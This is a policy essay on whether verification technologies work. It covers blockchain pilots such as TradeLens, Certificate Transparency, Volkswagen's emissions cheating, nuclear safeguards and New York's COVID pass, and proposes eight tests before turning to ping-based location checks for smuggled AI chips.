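Maersk, a Danish container line, followed a refrigerated shipment from East Africa to Europe and counted nearly 30 people and organisations that handled it and more than 200 exchanges between them. Much of this happened on paper. In 2018 Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens, a permissioned blockchain on which shipping lines, ports and customs offices could record where a container was and share its documents.

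TradeLens was meant to check that a container had reached a certain place and that its papers were genuine. A fraudster might forge a bill of lading, the document that entitles its holder to collect the goods, and an exporter might misdescribe the cargo to pay less duty. The platform could expose a document altered after filing, but it could not check what was inside the container.

The software worked, but Maersk's competitors had good reasons to hesitate. They would send information about their shipments and customers to a platform partly owned by a rival, and if it succeeded, they would depend on that rival for an essential service. The head of the German shipping line Hapag-Lloyd said publicly in 2018 that an industry platform could not belong to just Maersk and IBM.

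The two companies dropped their plan for a joint venture and set up an advisory board for other firms. In 2019 several of the largest lines joined, including MSC, CMA CGM and eventually Hapag-Lloyd, and together the members carried more than half of the world's container cargo. But the Chinese state-owned line COSCO backed a competing network, and many smaller companies never joined either network.

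A shared record of a shipment's journey needs almost everyone on the route to use it. If four organisations handle a shipment and each has an 80% chance of being on the platform, all four will be on it for only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of shipments. For the rest, the exporter still needs emails and paper and so pays for two systems, which better software would not have changed.

In November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced that they would close TradeLens, and they shut it down early the next year. Maersk said that the platform was viable but that the industry had not cooperated fully enough to make it profitable. The industry still needed digital documents, and in 2023 nine large shipping lines, including Maersk, committed to using electronic bills of lading by 2030, based on common standards that no single line owns.

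Other companies had similar trouble. In July 2019 Reuters reviewed 33 blockchain projects that large companies had announced over the previous four years. At least a dozen had not got past testing, and those that had were not yet widely used. Nasdaq and Citigroup had tested a system for payments in private securities. It worked, but a person familiar with the project said adopting it fully would have cost more than it was worth. A Nasdaq executive said of another product, for shareholder voting, that its advantage over ordinary technology "has not been obvious".

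The review came early, and a few of the projects did better later. One was a digital cash system backed by UBS and other banks, which made its first live payments in December 2023, about three years late. By contrast, the Australian Securities Exchange told Reuters it would replace its settlement system with a blockchain-based one in 2021, but halted the project in November 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. The exchange ran the country's main share settlement system and could have required brokers to use the new one, so the project did not fail because rivals were reluctant to join. An outside review by the consultancy Accenture found serious problems with the design.

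### Certificate Transparency

When someone visits their bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. It relies on a certificate, which is a statement signed by a company called a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to a particular web address. Browsers trust dozens of authorities, and nearly any of them can issue a certificate for nearly any address, so one careless or hacked authority puts nearly every site at risk.

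In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of Gmail users, almost all of them in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses had probably been exposed. DigiNotar had noticed the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The attack became public in late August because Google had built a list of its genuine keys into Chrome, and an Iranian user saw a warning about the false certificate. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt in September.

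Few website owners have a browser of their own to protect them. Google engineers therefore proposed that authorities put every certificate in a public append-only log, where the owner of an address could see it. They published the design, Certificate Transparency, as an internet standard in 2013. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to several logs, which different organisations run.
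2. Each log returns a signed, dated promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically a day.
3. The authority puts these promises in the finished certificate.
4. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the promises and shows a warning if there are too few.
5. Programs called monitors read the logs and alert the owner of an address when a new certificate for it appears.
6. If the owner did not ask for the certificate, the authority can revoke it, and browser makers can investigate the authority.

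The logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, the structure also used for Estonia's timestamps. Anyone who has saved a log's earlier summary hash can ask for a short proof that the current log contains all the old entries unchanged. A dishonest log operator could still show one version to the victim and another to everyone else, so outsiders need to compare the summary hashes they receive.

Browsers had to make certificate authorities log the certificates they issued, because an authority that wanted to hide its mistakes would not have volunteered. Chrome first required logging in 2015, for a class of certificates with extra identity checks. That September, Google found in the logs that a subsidiary of Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission. Google made Symantec log all its certificates and, after further problems, Chrome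 stopped trusting its old ones in 2018. In the same year Chrome and Apple began requiring logging for all new public certificates, and Firefox followed in 2025. No law required the authorities to take part, but a certificate that produces a warning in the most popular browsers is almost impossible to sell.

A false certificate can still do harm before anyone notices it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025. The company runs a monitoring service and admitted that its own alerts had failed.

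### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Car makers have to show that their vehicles meet legal limits on pollution. Diesel cars emit nitrogen oxides, which are important pollutants because they damage the lungs. Until 2017, regulators in Europe relied on a laboratory test in which the car stood on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The manufacturer chose and paid the testing company. In the United States, manufacturers did most of the tests themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated some of them.

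Stronger pollution controls can use more fuel or fluid and wear out parts, so a manufacturer benefits if they work fully only during the test. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test by checking the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the laboratory pattern, the car switched to its cleaner settings. On the road, the car emitted up to 40 times the US limit.

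Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference in 2013, when they put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. California's regulator followed up with its own tests. Volkswagen offered technical excuses and a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The affair has cost the company more than €30 billion.

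The laboratory instruments had measured the exhaust correctly. Officials could have known that the test was easy to beat, because the makers of most American heavy diesel engines had settled a case over similar software in 1998. In Europe, the Joint Research Centre had published road measurements in 2011 that showed emissions far above the limits. The European Commission was already preparing a road test when the scandal broke, and the scandal made it much harder for governments and manufacturers to delay the test.

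Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Technicians attach portable equipment to the exhaust and drive for 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on country roads and on motorways. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The road test at first allowed 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams, and from 2020 1.43 times as much for new models, or about 114. Part of this margin was for measurement error and part was a concession to manufacturers.

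Diesel cars approved under the later road rules emit far less nitrogen oxide in ordinary driving than their predecessors did. The test still has limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, so manufacturers know roughly what to prepare for. Software could also, in principle, look for signs of the test equipment. Regulators have therefore added other checks. The EPA announced in 2015 that it would test cars in ways manufacturers could not predict. Some cities use roadside sensors to measure the exhaust of passing cars, which gives the cars' software no chance to detect a test. Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

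### Nuclear seals and short-notice visits

Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories. The government under inspection might cheat, and it also controls the buildings, the staff and the roads.

Inspectors begin with the accounts. For each period they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

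opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100, ships 80 and ends with 519 has 1 kilogram unaccounted for, which may be due to theft or imprecise measurement. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a large plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Accounting alone can't show whether plutonium missing there was stolen or mismeasured.

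Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors have to remeasure. One traditional seal is a small metal cap on a wire that passes through the lid of a container. The IAEA photographs random scratches on the inside of the cap before use and later compares them with the returned seal, so a state can't simply replace it with a copy. Cameras record storage pools between visits. If the seal is intact and the footage shows nothing unusual, inspectors can accept last year's measurement of that container.

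This works only for places that the inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site where they regularly checked other buildings. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement, which many states have since accepted. It gives inspectors wider access, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of nuclear material.

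Seals can't force a government to follow the rules. In December 2002 North Korea broke the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. This was publicly known within days, but North Korea still left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The United States and the Soviet Union used a similar mix of equipment and access to check each other's missiles. Under a 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could X-ray large containers leaving the factory, because a permitted missile had a stage that closely resembled one from a banned missile. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah in return.

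New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. Each missile had a unique identification number. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after arriving in the country, and the base then had to stop moving missiles. They picked a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. Suppose 5 of 50 missiles carry more warheads than declared. One random choice has a 10% chance of finding a violation, but ten independent choices have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so a government that wants to cheat has to consider the whole series of inspections.

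The two countries carried out 328 of these inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The counting methods were as good as before, but the inspectors could no longer use them.

### Who owned the instrument and who had to take part

| Scheme | Who controlled the instrument | Who had to take part |
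|---|---|---|
| Clipper | The government designed the chip and held the keys; the user held the phone | Nobody |
| TradeLens | IBM and Maersk | Nobody |
| Certificate Transparency | Several log operators; anyone can run a monitor | Every authority that wants major browsers to accept its certificates |
| Car emissions before 2015 | Mostly the manufacturer or a laboratory it paid | Every manufacturer |
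| Car emissions now | Manufacturers and their laboratories, with independent checks by regulators | Every manufacturer |
| Nuclear safeguards | The IAEA, on the state's territory | States bound by an agreement, until they leave |

Clipper and TradeLens needed many people to adopt them voluntarily, but those people distrusted whoever controlled the system. A law requiring every shipping line to use TradeLens might have filled the gaps in its records, but it would also have given Maersk more power over its rivals. The later shipping standards avoid this problem because companies can exchange documents without joining a competitor's platform.

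Mandatory testing did not help much with car emissions while manufacturers knew exactly what the test would be. Regulators made progress when someone other than the manufacturer could choose the car and the road. Nuclear inspectors likewise choose which container to open, although they need the state's permission to be in the country.

Google had an interest in Certificate Transparency because it ran a browser, several logs and many of the websites at risk. But other organisations could also run logs, and a certificate authority could check Google's logs without trusting the company. The rule requiring everyone to take part was still a private decision by a few browser makers, who can change it without legislative approval.

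## What tests separate a durable tool from a fashionable one?

Officials considering a new technology can already consult several checklists to judge whether a tool could work and whether it is worth the money. These checklists are less useful for planning for people who will try to defeat the tool, or for deciding what should happen once it finds something wrong.

### Three existing checklists

Lindman and colleagues recommend asking whether a blockchain would be viable, valuable and vital, a test they adapted from one the consultancy Deloitte devised for AI. A blockchain is viable if engineers can make the service work with it, valuable if it brings a clear benefit, and vital if the service would be unworkable without it. Many early projects were only viable, because the organisations behind them mainly wanted to learn how to use the technology. Estonia's timestamps count as vital where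 an agency has to prove that nobody has changed a record. For other tasks, Estonian agencies found ordinary databases better.

The US Department of Homeland Security drew up a flowchart, which Yaga and colleagues included in their guide for NIST. It has six questions:

- Do you need a shared, consistent store of data?
- Does more than one organisation contribute to it?
- Will the records stay as they are, with no need to change or delete them?
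- Will sensitive personal identifiers stay out of it?
- Do the contributors find it hard to agree on who should control it?
- Do you want a tamperproof log of everything that they enter?

The flowchart directs anyone who answers no to something simpler, such as a spreadsheet or a database. Even six yeses mean only that a blockchain may be useful. The flowchart would rightly have pointed Groningen to a simpler tool, since nobody disputed that the city should control its own vouchers. But TradeLens could plausibly have answered yes to all six questions. The flowchart treats a dispute over control as a reason to use a blockchain, yet such a dispute kept Maersk's rivals away from TradeLens.

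The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has a checklist for methods of locating exported AI chips. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The security criterion covers attempts to defeat the method, which the two blockchain checklists leave out. But all four criteria describe only the method itself. A location check could meet them even if the export authority had too few staff to investigate its alarms, or if no law required a chip's owner to respond to the check.

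### The eight tests

The record of blockchain pilots and earlier schemes suggests eight questions, some of which overlap with these checklists:

1. Claim: can a measurement settle it?
2. Opponent: does the check hold when the party with a reason to cheat owns the equipment?
3. Input: who vouches for what enters the record?
4. Substitute: would an ordinary database, audit or inspection do?
5. Incentives: must the necessary parties join, or do they gain by it?
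6. Response: who acts on an alarm?
7. Replacement: can engineers change a broken part in the field?
8. Evidence: have paid opponents tried to beat the tool, and has anyone published the results?

The answers can't be added up into a score, because some failings can't be offset by strengths elsewhere, while others only cost money. If nobody can trust the entries in a record, excellent cryptography will not make the record reliable. But a chip whose key nobody can change may still be worth using if its owner plans to scrap the chip in four years.

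### Claim, opponent and input

Even when a claim concerns something physical, instruments may not be precise enough to check it. For example, they can miss a small amount of plutonium missing from a large plant. So a regulator needs to know how big a violation the tool could fail to detect. It also helps to write down in advance which result would show that the claim is false. If nobody can name such a result, the tool can only confirm what the company has told the regulator.

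Volkswagen, the standard warning about opponents, built both the car and the software that recognised the emissions test. A sensible reviewer assumes that the opponent owns the equipment, has read the manual and can practise in private. Such an opponent can eventually defeat most equipment, so the useful measure is how much that costs. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, guesses that extracting a private key from a TPM, a small security chip that stores a computer's keys, costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. Suppose that extracting the key from an AI chip costs $30,000, and that a smuggler makes $10,000 on each chip. If every chip costs that much, the smuggler loses money. But if most of the $30,000 goes on equipment and practice, and each further chip costs $500, the smuggler is in profit from the fourth chip onwards.

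One remedy for the input problem is to collect the same fact from two parties whose interests conflict. Nuclear inspectors compare what one plant reports shipping with what another reports receiving. The receiving plant has to account for every kilogram, so it has a reason to object when less arrives than the papers show. This works less well if both parties belong to the same company or answer to the same government.

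### Substitute and incentives

Groningen ran its vouchers on a blockchain before finding that a database would do. Several American states looked for a use for blockchain and found none. StateScoop's *What happened with blockchain in state government?* quotes Nebraska's chief information officer, Ed Toner, challenging anyone to name a widespread benefit of blockchain outside cryptocurrency. A task force in Illinois found no use for it. Vermont's chief information officer, John Quinn, said the state's most urgent projects were modernising old systems and building online portals for services, none of which required a blockchain.

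A fair comparison sets the new system against the best ordinary tool, not paper forms, and gives both the same budget and the same opponent. It should also count the ordinary tool's weaknesses. Inspectors, for example, are expensive and can take bribes, and a foreign government may refuse to let them in.

A tool also depends on companies' incentives to take part. TradeLens needed companies that had good reasons to stay out, whereas Certificate Transparency grew once browsers required it. These incentives matter most for the parties the tool is supposed to catch. Honest companies may join a voluntary scheme to reassure their customers, which can make it look successful while dishonest ones avoid it. A legal duty only helps if the authorities can tell who has failed to comply, so a register of AI chips needs a way to find unregistered chips.

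### What happens after an alarm?

When North Korea broke the seals on its nuclear material in 2002, the safeguards raised the alarm, but other governments could not agree on an effective response. Most alarms are much less certain, so the authorities first have to find out which ones are real.

Suppose a country has exported a million AI chips and smugglers have diverted 1% of them, or 10,000. A location check that catches 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 9,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones (1% of 990,000). More than half of its alarms would be wrong, even though it classifies at least 90% of each group correctly, because legitimate chips far outnumber diverted ones.

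The balance depends heavily on how common smuggling is and on whether investigators wait for a second sign of trouble:

| Chips diverted | Evidence needed for an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One failed check | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | One failed check | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1% | Two independent failed checks | 8,100 | 99 | 99% |

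The solution in the last row depends on the two checks going wrong for unrelated reasons. A chip behind a slow network connection may fail the same timing check every day, so the second check would have to be a different kind, such as a visit or a look at the shipping documents.

If an investigator can resolve 100 alarms a year, the 18,900 alarms in the first row would require 189 investigators. Chips sit together in servers and data centres, so one visit might resolve hundreds of alarms. The authority still needs enough staff, permission to enter the building and a penalty large enough to deter violations.

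The error rate also limits how severe an automatic response can be. Feldgoise told Tavenner that flags would give investigators at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, leads to follow. That would be a reasonable use of the check, given the figures above. A law that immediately shut down every flagged chip would disable 9,900 chips that were where they should be, perhaps in a hospital or a bank.

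### Replacing a broken part

In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the way a widely used security chip generated its keys. An attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained the chip. The cards also supported another type of key, so in November the government suspended the old certificates and let people update their cards online or at a service point. If the cards had supported only one type of key, the government would have had to replace every affected card.

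The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 raise the same problem on a larger scale. The companies wrote that the flaws are in the mathematics and have always existed, so even a perfectly built system has them if it uses the affected algorithms. Their own move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, was several years away, but they have brought it forward to the first half of 2027. They are not publishing their methods. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other US agencies had announced that discoveries by AI companies affected some cryptography in use, but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

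Neither statement names the algorithms, so outsiders have had to guess. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, studied the list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for and concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Many websites and devices use these curves for signatures, and the most common one is P-256. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the NSA already recommended larger keys before the discovery. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, writes that the security expert Bruce Schneier has since reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, though he did not yet know the details.

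Browser makers can react to such news quickly. On 4 December, Garrett calculated that Chrome's new timetable gave certificate authorities until about the end of the following week to stop signing other certificates with P-256 keys. Hardware is less flexible. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, an older method that makes signing much slower.

In an AI chip, the consequences depend on which key an attacker can break. Someone who could calculate the chip's private key from its public key could program an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer location checks in the chip's name while the chip itself was in Shenzhen. The chip also holds the manufacturer's public key, often in memory that nobody can rewrite, and uses it to check software updates. Someone who could forge the manufacturer's signature could load software that gives false reports. The usual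 remedy is a signed update, but the chip could no longer tell a genuine update from a forged one.

Nvidia's H100 chip is in a better position than many Intel server processors. Nvidia's documentation describes an identity key on a 384-bit curve, a size the NSA still accepts as a stopgap, while those Intel processors sign their attestations with P-256, a 256-bit curve. A data centre may need attestations from both the AI chip and the processor beside it.

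A manufacturer can prepare for a change of signature algorithm if the chip has spare protected memory and can run the new algorithm. The chip creates a new key and signs it with the old one, and from then on the verifier accepts only the new key. This has to happen before anyone can forge the old signature, because after that an impostor could use a forged signature to introduce their own key. Old signed reports can also remain credible if an outside service such as Estonia's timestamped them while the algorithm was still sound, because the timestamp shows that they are older than the forgers' methods.

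Hurst suggests that buyers ask a supplier to demonstrate how to change the algorithm a device uses to check its firmware, the basic software that controls it. If the only way is to replace the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. The NSA similarly warned that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

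The new algorithms may not last either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was affected. Otto reports that in early December the company published a theoretical result about the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards, which left it "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Valsorda finds the result reassuring if anything, because it suggests that the AI companies have been attacking the standards and that this is the best they have found. Planning for more than one change of algorithm would be prudent for a chip register that has to last thirty years.

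Having a way to change an algorithm does not mean people will use it. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address system. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST can still find federal addresses without it.

### Who has tried to break it?

Before the Clipper chip went on sale, the US government let five outside experts examine its secret encryption algorithm, and they found no significant weakness. They had reviewed only the algorithm, and the flaw Blaze found the following year was in the checksum.

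A convincing trial covers everything an opponent could reach, including the staff, the repair process and the office that issues replacement keys. The testers should earn more if they succeed, and their reward should reflect what a real cheat would gain. If a device guards a billion dollars' worth of chips, an unclaimed $10,000 prize is weak evidence that it is secure. The results should include failed attacks and the time and money spent on them, so others can judge how hard the testers tried.

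Regulators can check some results without understanding the mathematics. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the attack on the HAWK signature scheme runs in a few hours against a weaker version. Anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers keys and signs messages. A modest speed-up in attacking a cipher is much harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof of the speed-up, but an expert may still have to check that the theorem says what its authors intended.

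Anthropic and OpenAI describe the usual practice in cryptography: "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." By that standard, the algorithms with the newly found weaknesses had earned trust, since they had been in use for years. A good test result therefore has to be recent as well as thorough, and testers should have access to the strongest AI models an opponent could use.

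The two companies have withheld their methods because publishing everything at once might help attackers. But a supplier can publish who tested the tool, what they were allowed to try and whether they succeeded, and withhold the details until customers have had time to fix the problem.

### Trying the tests on New York's COVID pass

New York's COVID pass, the Excelsior Pass, played no part in the choice of the eight tests. The state launched it in March 2021 using IBM's blockchain-based health pass, and StateScoop describes it as one of the few active uses of blockchain by a state government. Residents entered their name, date of birth and a few other details, and the state looked for a match in its vaccination and test records. If it found one, it issued a QR code, which a stadium or restaurant could scan and check against the visitor's ID.

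A visitor's claim to be vaccinated was easy to check, because the state's records either contained a vaccination or did not. But the other guests wanted to know whether the visitor was likely to infect them, and the vaccination pass became a poorer guide to that when the Omicron variant spread in late 2021.

Passes were hard to forge, but a visitor could use someone else's. Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy campaigner, obtained another person's pass with their permission in 11 minutes, using information from the internet. That pass would have worked at any door where staff did not ask for identification.

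The pass was also vulnerable because it relied on the state's vaccination records, so a false entry could produce a genuine pass. In January 2022, prosecutors charged two nurses on Long Island with selling forged vaccination cards and entering the false vaccinations in the state's database. The nurses had allegedly made more than $1.5 million.

The pass did worst on the substitute test. The EU's COVID certificate was also a QR code, but it needed only a digital signature and a shared list of authorized issuers' public keys. European countries issued more than two billion of these certificates without a blockchain. In August 2021, New York added a second version of its pass, based on a similar standard for signed health records. Many places also accepted paper vaccination cards.

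The pass did fairly well on the other tests. New York City began requiring restaurants, gyms and theatres to check vaccinations in August 2021, which gave people a reason to carry some form of proof. If a check failed, staff could simply turn the visitor away. The state could also replace the software and reissue the codes without touching any hardware. There was independent evidence too, since Cahn made the best-known attempt to beat the pass without being hired to do so.

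By 2022 the state had issued more than 10 million passes. The original contract with IBM was for $2.5 million, but press reports later put the total cost at more than $60 million, including work by consultants. It is hard to say how much of this paid for the blockchain. The city dropped its vaccination rule in March 2022, and the state closed the pass in July 2023.

By applying these tests in 2021, New York could have learned that it should issue signed codes, leave out the blockchain, and worry about the vaccination records and the identity check at the door. It could not have used them to predict the rise in cost or the closure, which came because people no longer had to prove their vaccination. A buyer who applies the claim test should also ask how long anyone will need the claim checked.

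### Hindsight, few successes and the value of experiments

New York is only one case. Anyone who now applies the tests to it, or to any of the other schemes, already knows how the scheme ended. Eight yes-or-no questions also allow 256 combinations of answers, but only about a dozen schemes are well documented, so some pattern of answers would separate the successes from the failures even if the questions were irrelevant.

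There are also few successes to learn from, and all of them had powerful sponsors, such as Google, the Estonian state and the governments behind the IAEA, which could support them through difficult early years. A strong sponsor is evidently not enough, since Clipper had the US government behind it and TradeLens had IBM and Maersk, and both failed. But sponsorship could still matter more than any of the eight tests.

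A fairer trial would apply the tests to current proposals, publish the answers and revisit them in five years. Two or more people should assess each proposal separately before discussing it. If informed assessors often disagree about whether a tool passes a test, the test needs rewording.

Another objection is that strict tests would have stopped useful experiments. An official who required a tool to pass all eight on the first day would have rejected two of the best tools on record. Estonia had no record of successful use when it began testing its timestamps in 2008. Certificate Transparency would have failed the incentives test in 2013, because no browser yet required certificate authorities to take part. Lindman and colleagues list experimentation among the things that help blockchain projects succeed.

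This objection is right about early research. The tests are meant for a later decision, when a government is about to rely on a tool or write it into law. An experiment needs a question, a modest budget, an end date and a promise to publish the result, and it should do little harm if it fails. Vermont, for example, planned to try a blockchain for tracking hemp from seed to sale because hemp was a regulated crop but fairly harmless, according to StateScoop. The supplier turned out to have too little experience with blockchain, and the state put the project on hold. The same problem would have been much more serious in a system that tracked medicines.

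A law can leave room for experiments by setting out what a check must achieve without naming the technology. CSET's researchers recommend a similar approach for AI chips, in which BIS would at first let companies use any location check that meets their four criteria.

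## Can regulators check where AI chips are?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

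Timing a working chip's replies can usually show that it is outside China, and Congress is close to telling the Commerce Department to require some check of this kind. But a customer in a restricted country may still be using a chip located in a permitted country.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. The number of chips in these schemes is a minimum for the total smuggled, because it leaves out schemes that nobody has caught. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the trade is hidden. For example, if the exposed schemes moved 100,000 chips, the true total would be 200,000 with half the trade hidden and a million with 90% hidden.

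The way companies sell AI chips makes smuggling easier. American firms design most of them, but factories abroad make them, so a chip may never pass through an American port. It may then go from a server manufacturer to a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, traces likely routes into China using Chinese government records, trade data and company records. The routes include purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and a $4.6 billion chip importer that American officials were already examining.

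Some of China's AI chip supply is not American. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs, so a location check built into Nvidia's products would not have revealed those orders.

### Timing a chip's reply

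Ping-based location verification uses the private key that the manufacturer seals inside a chip, together with trusted "landmark" servers at known places. It works as follows:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied and that the reply is new.
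4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.
5. Other landmarks repeat the process. The chip must be somewhere inside all of the resulting circles.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. It has to cover the distance twice, so

maximum distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. A cautious regulator might instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, and get a limit of 1,500 km.

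The chip is probably much closer than that. The formula treats the whole delay as travel time, but cables rarely run straight, network equipment slows signals, and the chip takes a moment to sign its reply. These all delay the reply, and nothing can make it travel faster than light. So a quick reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one may come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a busy network. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

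Congestion makes the circle larger. A chip 300 km from a landmark could reply in just over 3 milliseconds on an empty network. If traffic adds 7 milliseconds, the reply time shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km. The server can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, because extra delay never makes a chip look closer than it is. If five attempts take 10, 14, 6, 22 and 7 milliseconds, the limit is 600 km. Repetition doesn't help with a constant delay, such as one caused by an indirect cable route, but a closer landmark might.

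CSET says the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that scale, a timing error of a third of a millisecond matters, and the method can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

Export rules mostly depend on which country a chip is in, which is often easier to check than its exact location. Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, because even light would take longer to make the round trip. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond, and ordinary congestion could delay the reply enough to leave the result unclear. A regulator using this method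 in Vietnam would need more landmarks and better connections than in Singapore.

Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer. The demonstration shows that the chips can sign and that the timing works. It is weaker evidence of how the check would perform against well-funded smugglers trying to defeat it.

### Comparing pings with inspections

The most detailed comparison of location checks is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They examined five families of methods:

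- In a physical inspection, someone visits the data centre and looks at the chips.
- In a mail-in inspection, the owner sends hardware to the inspector.
- In a video inspection, the owner shows the hardware on camera.
- Inventory management tools keep a list of the chips an owner has.
- Geolocation mechanisms estimate a chip's position from satellite signals (GPS), from the networks it connects to (topology) or from the timing of its replies (pings).

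CSET's four criteria require a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

In both methods that passed, the verifier makes the crucial observation. The inspector sees the chip, or the landmark server does the timing. With most of the others, the owner supplies the picture, the parcel or the list, so the regulator faces the input problem again. *Chip Wall*, a law journal note by Shao (2026), aptly calls one group of geolocation methods "asset-reported".

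CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. One likely reason is that each new data centre means another trip for an inspector, while a landmark server can time many more chips at little extra cost. CSET expects the advantage of pings to grow as companies install more chips.

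The result shows that the ranking does not depend on any one set of numbers within the ranges CSET considered. But the ten million scenarios are combinations of assumptions rather than observations of smugglers, so an assumption they all share could still be wrong. Nobody has yet run a national system that could be used to check the model.

CSET recommends using pings to find chips that may have moved and physical inspections to follow up, which makes sense when most alarms could be false. It expects such a system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". CSET also writes that the system's "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention.

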